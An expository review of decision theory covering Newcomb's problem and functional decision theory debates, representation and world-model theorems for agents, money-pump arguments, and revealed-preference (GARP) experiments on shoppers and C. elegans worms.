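Neal thinks statistics could never predict a person's choice with an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. A participant might change their mind because a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks, so the predictor would have to simulate both the participant's thoughts and the room. This is far beyond present technology. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person, and nobody knows whether an inexact one would be good enough.

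Neal assumes that such a detailed simulation would be conscious. A participant then cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and the two are equally likely. One-boxing costs them $1,000 if they are real, and puts $1 million in the real person's box if they are the simulation. On average, it gains ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500. This calculation counts only the effects of the choice, so one-boxing is now the better choice under causal decision theory too. In terms of the program, the participant doesn't know whether step 2 or step 4 is running, and overwriting the result of step 2 would change the prediction.

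This argument works only if the simulation cares about the real person. If each cared only about themselves, the choice would matter only to the real one, and causal decision theory would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one they are. The simulation must also be conscious. If simulations are not conscious, participants know that they are real, and Neal would treat the prediction like a statistical one.

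Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The real person occasionally gets the extra $1,000, and if one simulation takes both boxes, the other two usually outvote it. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal uses this example to refute the idea that a person and their simulations are one agent that must always make the same choice. It does not refute functional decision theory, because the person and all three simulations can follow the same randomising policy even when their choices differ.

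### Whether the predictor runs the same program

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor doesn't have to run anything like the participant's algorithm. It might only ask where people are from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory would then seem to treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill counts this against the theory, since the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept it. Several defenders reply that taking both boxes is right in this case, because choosing differently would not change anyone's nationality. They therefore agree with Neal about statistical predictors.

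The theories' recommendations depend on the mechanism as follows, assuming that participants don't know enough to work out the prediction:

| How the predictor works | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses statistics about similar people | One box | Both | Both |
| Runs a simulation that the participant might be | One box | One box | One box |
| Runs the participant's algorithm, and the participant knows they are not the simulation | One box | Both | One box |

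Functional and causal decision theory disagree only in the last row. The result for programs applies to people in such a case only if there is a fact about which program a person runs and whether the predictor runs the same one.

The participant need not be certain that the prediction depends on the output of their algorithm. Suppose it does with probability *s*, and that otherwise the contents of the box have nothing to do with that output. One-boxing then has an expected gain of *s* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so functional decision theory recommends it if *s* is above 0.1%. This also helps with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines turning a mindless process like the lesion into a predictor by tiny steps, and finds it implausible that one tiny step could change the right choice from two boxes to one. Defenders answer that a tiny step can also change the right choice when someone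 wants the cheaper of two hotels and the price of one slowly rises. The comparison works if running the same algorithm is a matter of degree or of probability.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs a participant's algorithm. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means the same on both, the second computes the sum and reverses its sign. But if the second comes from a country where people use the minus sign for positive numbers, both compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary, and that it is just as arbitrary whether we count the predictor as running the participant's algorithm. On a loose enough reading, some process in the US economy might match the algorithm too. The participant would then have to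 imagine a different economy for each choice, although the economy is clearly irrelevant to the boxes.

One defender replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate each state of one into a state of the other, and that this is enough. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the person says "two boxes", we should match the outputs by their effect on the money. This answers the example well, because how the predictor fills the box determines which translation matters. But it leaves open how much two systems can differ internally and still count as running the same program, and an imperfect simulation of a brain differs from the brain in more than its labels.

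In his reply to MacAskill, Demski agrees that this is a big challenge for the theory. He argues that others face it too, because anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on computation needs to know which computations a brain performs. He also suggests that these dependencies might be subjective, as prior probabilities are. If so, two people in the same situation could interpret the predictor differently and reach different answers without either making a mistake. The theory also needs an account of logical counterfactuals. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

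Software comes much closer to what the theory requires. A predictor could predict an AI program's choice perfectly by running an exact copy of it in the same artificial surroundings. Neal says that the standard problem is about people, and that the right choice for an AI system might not be right for a person. Among other things, it is unclear whether a program and its exact copy would be two conscious beings or one.

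### Designing an agent and judging a choice

Schwarz thinks that even if a person and a predictor do run the same program, the argument for one-boxing confuses the question of what to do now with an engineer's question about which decision rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting how people react threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. According to functional decision theory, you should not pay, because the blackmailer would probably not have threatened the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

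MacAskill makes a similar distinction between a standard for judging choices and a procedure for making them. Checkmate determines who has won a game of chess, but players do better by following maxims about rooks and queens than by thinking only about checkmate. His most extreme example against functional decision theory has two open boxes, a free one on the left and one on the right that costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You see the bomb and a note saying she expected you to go right. Functional decision theory still tells you to go left and burn to death. MacAskill thinks people who know exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one.

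Demski compares this to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. People who always go left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100. Before the prediction, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. Other defenders object that people who follow MacAskill's principle can't keep some valuable promises. For example, a driver might be willing to rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town. Paying would bring him nothing once they arrived, so a traveller who follows the principle wouldn't pay, and the driver would leave him in the desert.

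These replies show that functional decision theory can be a good rule to build into an agent. They will persuade someone who has already seen the bomb only if that person accepts that a choice should be judged by the policy behind it. Schwarz does not accept this, but he admits that he cannot prove his view from neutral premises. He also doubts that functional decision theory is the best design. An engineer would avoid it in a world where agents were punished for using it, and in a world like ours would build a causal agent that cares about others. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and one with a vengeful streak would refuse to pay blackmailers. Both would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks it practically never arises.

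One commenter on MacAskill's critique, who defends a closely related theory, concedes that the bomb example may be a problem for that theory when applied to people. If the simulation also sees a bomb, then anyone who sees one might be the simulation, and going left would save the real person $100. But people may care about themselves and not about anyone who merely thinks like them. Such a person would reason that the choice matters to them only if they are real, and would go right. The commenter's theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". He thinks this is a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for the design of AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to give them such values.

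## Theorems on which systems can or must be described as ideal agents

The dispute over Newcomb's problem was partly about whether there is a fact about which program a person runs. The same question arises about utilities and beliefs, because someone's choices may fit an idealised agent even if nothing in their head corresponds to those utilities and beliefs. Two kinds of theorem bear on this. Representation theorems and related results show when an observer *can* describe a system as an ideal agent, which is nearly always. World-model theorems show what information a system *must* contain if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

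### Utilities from preferences

The best-known representation theorem is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes *B* at least as much as *A*, and *C* at least as much as *B*, it likes *C* at least as much as *A*.
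- **Continuity.** If *B* lies between *A* and *C* in the agent's ranking, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers *B* to *A*, it also prefers a 30% chance of *B* to a 30% chance of *A* when the other 70% is the same in both lotteries, and likewise for any other percentage.

An agent's preferences obey these axioms exactly when some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. Demski sums this up by saying that rational decision making is "best-average-case decision making".

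The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive numerical utilities from preferences. Suppose you like a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the continuity axiom implies that some lottery between them is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Bangkok would have a utility of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, just as one temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

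You must then prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok in the coin toss with the equally good lottery, which has a ¾ chance of Cardiff. The coin toss is therefore as good as a ½ × ¾ + ½ = 7/8 chance of Cardiff, which is more than 80%. The main idea of the proof is that we can reduce any lottery in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

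Whether anybody obeys the axioms depends on what a preference is. The encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are judgements, there may be no answer to which of these someone prefers. If preferences are only choices, as many economists assume, the completeness axiom holds automatically, because a person offered two options has to end up with one. But the utility function is then only an as-if description of the choices.

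### The same preferences with different beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so their theorem doesn't reveal what anyone believes. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda objected to using such a theorem to infer people's beliefs from their choices. He argued that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining them with utilities.

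*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through Zynda's example and several others. We can apply two of them to the walker who had to decide about an umbrella:

| | Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Score for taking it | Score for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Zynda's description | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 |
| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

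Zynda multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1. Certainty becomes 10, but the two beliefs add up to 11. He then multiplies each belief by the corresponding utility, as usual, but subtracts that utility from the product. Taking the umbrella gets a score of (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45. Every score is nine times the standard one, so the ranking stays the same.

The walker in the last row thinks rain is unlikely, but cares three times as much as the standard walker about what happens in the rain and half as much about what happens in dry weather. Taking the umbrella scores 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. This walker makes all the same choices as the standard one.

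Some philosophers hold that beliefs are only a way of summarising preferences, so all three rows mean the same thing. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the opposite view, that beliefs are real psychological states which help to cause preferences. On that view, Zynda's numbers are probably just another notation for the same beliefs, but the walker in the last row has different beliefs. This seems right, because we could distinguish that walker from the standard one by asking them whether it will rain, but not from their preferences between acts alone.

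Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that these theorems neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rules of rational choice, the two jobs people commonly give them. The objection applies to inferring from a good fit that the agent stores these particular numbers and multiplies them, not to the mathematics.

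### Beliefs and goals for any system

Savage's theorem starts from preferences, but an observer of an animal or a robot sees only behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which behaviour an observer can explain by beliefs and goals. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, including the probability of each response if it acts at random. The observer then attributes to the system an imagined environment and a definition of success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes", so it need not resemble the real one.

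Every system has at least one permissible attribution, which places it in an environment where success is impossible. All behaviour is equally good there, so a rock, a person and a roulette wheel all do as well as anything could. This attribution is trivial because it fits every system.

A stricter condition is that no other behaviour would be as good, given the system's attributed beliefs and goal, so that anyone who knew them could work out exactly what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an attribution if and only if it is deterministic.

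Consider a toy frog that croaks after a noise and stays quiet after a silence. We attribute to it the following beliefs:

1. At each step, there is a noise or a silence, with equal chances.
2. After each correct response, there is a 50% chance of a prize. "Correct" means croaking after a noise and staying quiet after a silence.
3. After one wrong response, there will never be another prize.

The goal is to win at least one prize, and the frog cannot tell whether it has won. The toy frog always responds correctly, so its chance of having won nothing halves at every step and approaches zero. A frog that makes its first mistake at the third step wins with probability 1 − ¼ = ¾, and one that croaks at random wins with probability ⅓. Any possible mistake lowers the chance of winning, so the toy frog's behaviour is the only optimal one.

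We could do the same for a frog that croaks after silences, or for any other deterministic machine, by changing what counts as correct. This would not work for the frog that croaks at random, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one deterministic frog must do at least as well.

In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of systems with a goal may have no special feature that an observer could detect. They admit that saying an animal believes it must do exactly what it does would rarely, if ever, help to explain it. Their mathematics does not yet capture Dennett's view that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. It also cannot represent someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits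 but does not believe that the square of that number is 49.

They suspect that the solution lies in the limits on what a system can do. For example, a driver needs the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he takes the wrong one, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time, which is the best that anyone without a memory can do. Tossing a coin is therefore the single best strategy for drivers with this limitation, although a driver who remembers can do better.

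McGregor and colleagues also find that the beliefs an observer attributes to an agent can differ from beliefs in the ordinary sense. Suppose an agent's first attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.9, but the agent never learns the result. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt worked, and action B would bring a first success if it failed. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because A can succeed only if the agent already has. An observer might conclude that the agent is sure its first attempt failed. For any agent without limitations like the driver's, the observer can update the attributed beliefs by the usual rules of probability, provided the observer also assumes at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. This makes it hard to separate what the agent expects from what matters to it.

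### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to avoid trivial attributions by asking whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. A device description gives the system's reaction to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and derives the reactions from it. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. For the neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a much better description than a long list of numerical weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

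To make this exact, they start with a probability of ½ that the system is an agent and ½ that it is a device. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over many possible devices, and do the same for agents. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent. If the behaviour is nine times as probable for agents as for devices, that probability is 90%.

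They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The devices could also make mistakes. The possible agents each had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes took a wrong step.

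| Behaviour of the triangle | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Moves in circles | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent, by more than 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device, with a probability of 92% |

These verdicts are sensible except for the last, where neither description is any good. The method also handles the toy frog well. To describe the frog as an agent, we had to write its whole table of reactions into the definition of success, which makes the agent description longer than the device description with no benefit.

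But the classification depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. Orseau and colleagues classed it as an agent when they considered agents that could change goals, but it would have counted as a device if they had considered only agents with fixed goals.

Orseau and colleagues also consider including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does with environments. A device program can then contain a general procedure for pursuing goals, so it never needs to be much longer than the agent description. If they instead penalise slow programs, the devices may do so badly that everything looks like an agent, and they suggest giving agents a lower weight to compensate. No fact about the system being described determines the size of this correction,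 and they accept that the probability is subjective. Their method can therefore show that an agent description is useful to a particular observer, which is close to what Dennett wanted, but not that the system is an agent regardless of the observer.

### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about programs. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every automaton with a finite number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through states *A*, *B*, *A*, *B* over four minutes. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, so we can call its states in those four minutes *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we define *A* as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and *B* as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that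 the molecules in his wall were moving in some pattern that matched the word processor WordStar. He concluded that something is a computer only in relation to someone who interprets it as one.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, and an object that implements the program must match those cases too. Chalmers admitted that this requirement alone excludes too little, because an object containing something like a clock and a dial can match any automaton that takes no inputs, even in cases that never arise.

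He therefore added a condition about structure. The state of a real program has many parts, such as memory cells, and each must correspond to a separate part of the object. The object's parts must also affect one another as the program specifies. A rock is very unlikely to satisfy this for a complicated program. The condition also distinguishes the thermostat that stores one fact from the one that logs every reading, although they behave identically.

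McGregor and colleagues' result shows that Chalmers's first condition would not stop attributions of beliefs and goals from being trivial. Their observer knows what the system would do with every possible input, and can still find an attribution that fits any deterministic system. A condition on internal structure could help, but an observer would have to look inside the system to check it. Such a condition would also partly answer MacAskill's worry that the US economy might count as running someone's decision algorithm, since the economy would count only if its parts interacted in the right way.

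### What a capable agent's choices reveal

None of these theorems requires the agent to be right about the world. The toy frog would behave the same way even if there were no prizes. Other theorists have asked what an agent must know to succeed in its actual environment. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

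Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the term is loose and covers everything from learned simulators to networks that generate observations and actions together.

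The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can reach each one from any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses its actions. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent is competent to depth *n* with failure rate *δ* if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time and *δ* is 0.2, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

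#### The extraction procedure

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. We can't see the door or look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch its first move.

1. We offer the robot a choice between two goals. Either way, it must push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt.
2. If its first move is to the left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If its first move is to the right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.
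3. We repeat the question for every *r* from 0 to 10 and note where the robot switches from right to left.

If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings in ten tries is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best possible robot therefore goes right when *r* is 6 and left when *r* is 7. From this switch we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole transition function.

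A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close. With a failure rate of 0.4, it must pick an option at least 60% as likely as the better one. At *r* = 7, the options have chances of 62% and 38%, so it could still go right and switch only at *r* = 8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 could not make this mistake.

If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

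√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each push adds two subgoals, the push and its result, and the first move adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound on the error is 0.16 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.016 at depth 2,001, so it falls about tenfold when depth increases a hundredfold. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its failure rate does not rise on long enough goals. But it may know little about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 201 would be 0.0035, which is larger than the probability of 0.001 being estimated.

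The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open the door in one step, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about any particular transition probability can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect.

They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The environment was tiny, but the result shows that the method can work on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

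#### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise their actions, if their failure rate is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent with a failure rate of ½ could answer every question by tossing a coin. This would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success, but its answers would reveal nothing about its environment.

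Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. We can ask the robot whether it would rather have the door open once or stay shut several times in a row, instead of counting openings. Suppose a perfect robot prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. If the door opens with probability *p*, then *p* is at most (1 − *p*)³ and at least (1 − *p*)⁴, so these two answers narrow *p* to between about 0.276 and 0.318.

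The theorem also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because there is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door often enough. The agent needs to think only about its first move, when it decides which result is likelier, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing it.

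The extension therefore depends heavily on stating the goals in terms of the true states of the world, which means the agent must have information about states it can't recognise. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be perfect without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

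### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Like the noughts-and-crosses program that never compares moves, a robot could look up its actions in an enormous table. It would pass every test the table covered, and we could extract the probabilities from its choices even though the table contains none, just as we could estimate accident rates from an insurer's price list.

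The theorem thus concerns information rather than mechanism, but it still establishes more than Savage's does. An observer can fit beliefs and utilities to a robot that acts at random, but these may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the actual world. They criticise an older result, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often quote as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller is deterministic, which would be true even of a controller that always did the same thing.

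Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans with its model. Some train a second program to read the state of a game from a neural network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network moves as if the state of the game had changed. If it does, the information helps cause its choices. The extraction procedure can't show this, but it works on systems whose insides nobody can examine.

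It is also unclear how many real agents meet the theorem's conditions, which involve goals that few people would give a robot, such as making a door open at most 63 times in 100. An agent could be good at long, useful tasks but confused by such requests, and we would then learn little from its answers. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too. The theorem would cover ordinary competence only if someone proved it for the goals that people actually give to agents.

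### Can inconsistent agents be exploited?

Theorists also argue that capable agents must have consistent preferences, because otherwise others could exploit them. The standard version of this argument is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to defend transitivity. Suppose a traveller with a ticket to Amsterdam likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, but strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. She is willing to swap her ticket for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay $10 to swap back to Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket and $10 less, and someone could repeat the trades to take more of her money.

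The argument assumes that she considers each trade without looking ahead to later ones. If she foresees the last trade, she can compare keeping Bangkok with returning to Amsterdam $10 poorer, and choose Bangkok. Philosophers have revised the argument to answer such objections.

Gaps in her preferences are harder to exploit than cycles. Suppose she can't compare Bangkok with Cardiff. She might trade a Bangkok ticket and a $10 voucher for a Cardiff ticket, then trade the Cardiff ticket for a Bangkok ticket alone, losing the voucher. She can prevent this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. So she doesn't have to complete her preferences to avoid being exploited.

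Even if the argument worked, it would not show that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If we assign a high utility to histories in which it twitches at every moment, and a low utility to all others, the robot maximises utility perfectly. The same method makes the traveller consistent if we suppose that she values going round the circle of trades and pays $10 to do it.

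Anyone who calls her irrational must therefore limit what she may care about, for example to her final ticket and her remaining money. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher John Broome instead defends transitivity by including more in the description of each option. He holds that if the alternatives on offer change how someone sees a car, the description of the car should include that. But if we may redescribe every option after the fact, no choice can violate transitivity. Economists who test purchases for cycles using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and researchers who fit utilities to language models' answers, therefore have to fix in advance what counts as the same option.

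Once the outcomes are fixed, exploitation gives agents a reason to become more consistent, but only where someone can exploit them. A trader who loses money on every cycle of trades will probably notice or go bankrupt. Nobody profits from someone who can't rank literacy against longevity, so that gap in their preferences may last indefinitely.

An agent also doesn't need to be consistent to have the competence that Richens and colleagues study. They deliberately leave out von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current AI agents don't satisfy. They require only that the agent usually achieves the goals it is given. The twitching robot satisfies the axioms but would fail nearly all of those goals.

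## Choice experiments with animals and people

Experimenters can test whether an animal's or a person's choices fit any utility function if they fix in advance what counts as the same option. Choices pass the usual test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), exactly when some utility function fits them. Most people fail harder versions of this test and a tiny worm has passed an easy one, so the meaning of a result depends heavily on how difficult the version was.

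### How the test works

Suppose a shopper spends $8 on apples and oranges on each of two days.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | She buys | Cost that day of her other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | $7 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 |

On day 1, she could have bought 3 apples and 2 oranges and had $1 left for another apple. She chose 2 apples and 3 oranges instead. If more fruit is better than less, she must strictly prefer what she chose to 3 apples and 2 oranges. On day 2, the same reasoning gives the opposite preference. No utility function can rank each purchase above the other, so she violates GARP. GARP also rules out longer cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

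If she had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on day 1 and 2 apples and 4 oranges on day 2, each purchase would have cost $10 on the other day, which was more than she could afford. Her choices would therefore not conflict.

Economists usually measure the severity of violations with Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, explain how it works. At an efficiency of 95%, we conclude that a shopper prefers what she bought to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost less than 95% of what she spent. The index is the highest efficiency at which no violations remain. On both days in the example, the shopper spent $8 and the fruit she rejected would have cost $7, so the index is 0.875, as if she had thrown away 12.5% of her money.

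A single bad violation can lower the index, however consistent the other choices are. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes other measures, including the amount of money a trader could extract from each violation. The index also doesn't reliably measure how unstable someone's preferences are. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example of a consumer who switches between two sets of preferences, and whose index can rise as the two sets become more different.

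A pass means little if random choices would usually pass too. The shopper fails only if she spends less than a third of her money on apples on day 1 and less than a third on oranges on day 2. If she divided her money at random, she would pass eight times in nine. Testing her on more budgets gives her more chances to contradict herself. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compares people with a language model, 99.9% of simulated random choosers fail.

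### Worms choosing between two foods

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with only 302 neurons. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the worm's choices between two kinds of bacteria were consistent with GARP. One of the two kinds makes worms grow faster.

A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle of its body where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one food. The worm could swing its head from one stream to the other. Worms suck in bacteria by contracting their throats, and Katzen and colleagues used electrodes to count these contractions, or pumps, for 12 minutes. Each pump takes in about the same volume of liquid, so halving the density of a food doubles the number of pumps needed to eat a given amount. The researchers treated pumps as money, each of which the worm could spend on only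 one of the foods, and set the price of each food through its density.

The researchers tested 203 worms on seven combinations of densities of two foods. About half the worms had previously spent a day with both foods. At equal densities, both groups preferred the better food, and the experienced worms preferred it more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups ate mostly the other one. Each group's average choices satisfied GARP. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fitted these choices well.

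This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random choices would pass the seven-budget test 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which random choices would pass only 6% of the time. The simulated worms passed at least 98% of the time, but no real worm faced the 11 budgets. Each real worm also faced only one of the original seven, to keep it from getting full, so the experiment could not test whether any individual chose consistently, and average choices can be consistent even when individuals' choices are not.

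#### Steering by head bends

On the fitted curve, the worms never spend a smaller share of their pumps on the better food as it becomes relatively cheaper, which explains the result. Katzen and colleagues prove that with two goods, anyone who follows this rule passes GARP on any set of budgets. The shopper, for example, had to break the rule to violate GARP, by spending less than a third of her money on apples when they were cheap and more than two thirds when they were expensive. The shape of the curve almost guaranteed a pass, so the harder simulated test added little independent evidence.

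A worm can follow this rule without calculating anything. It pumps at nearly the same rate in both foods, so what it eats depends on how long its head stays in each stream. As it crawls, it bends its head from side to side, and bends it further towards the side that smells better. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut a bend short when the food gets worse and others extend it when the food gets better. If these effects grow steadily with the difference between the foods, the worm will spend more time on the better side and its choices will satisfy GARP.

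Katzen and colleagues also looked for a neuron that represents utility. One pair of smell-sensing neurons, called AWC, responded when the food changed from better to worse, and did so more strongly in experienced worms. But its activity matched neither the utility of what the worms chose nor the value of the food on offer, so the utility function is an as-if description so far. The researchers also do not know what the worms are maximising. Worms maximising the total amount of food, the amount of the better food or growth should have fed almost entirely from one stream, but they usually ate from both.

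Katzen and colleagues distinguish consistent choice from logical reasoning, and say that neither requires the other. In their worm, for example, a rule for bending the head is enough to produce consistent choices. A person could also reason carefully about every purchase and still choose inconsistently, if they misremember a price, for instance.

### Worms that prefer in a circle

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) found that *C. elegans* worms can have circular preferences. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with two attractive smells or tastes at different edges, and counted how many went to each. They compared 378 pairs of options, using seven substances at various strengths.

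At certain odour strengths, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent, as can happen when voters choose between three candidates. Iwanir and colleagues ruled out this explanation by retesting the minority that had picked trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. On the second try, most of these worms went to diacetyl.

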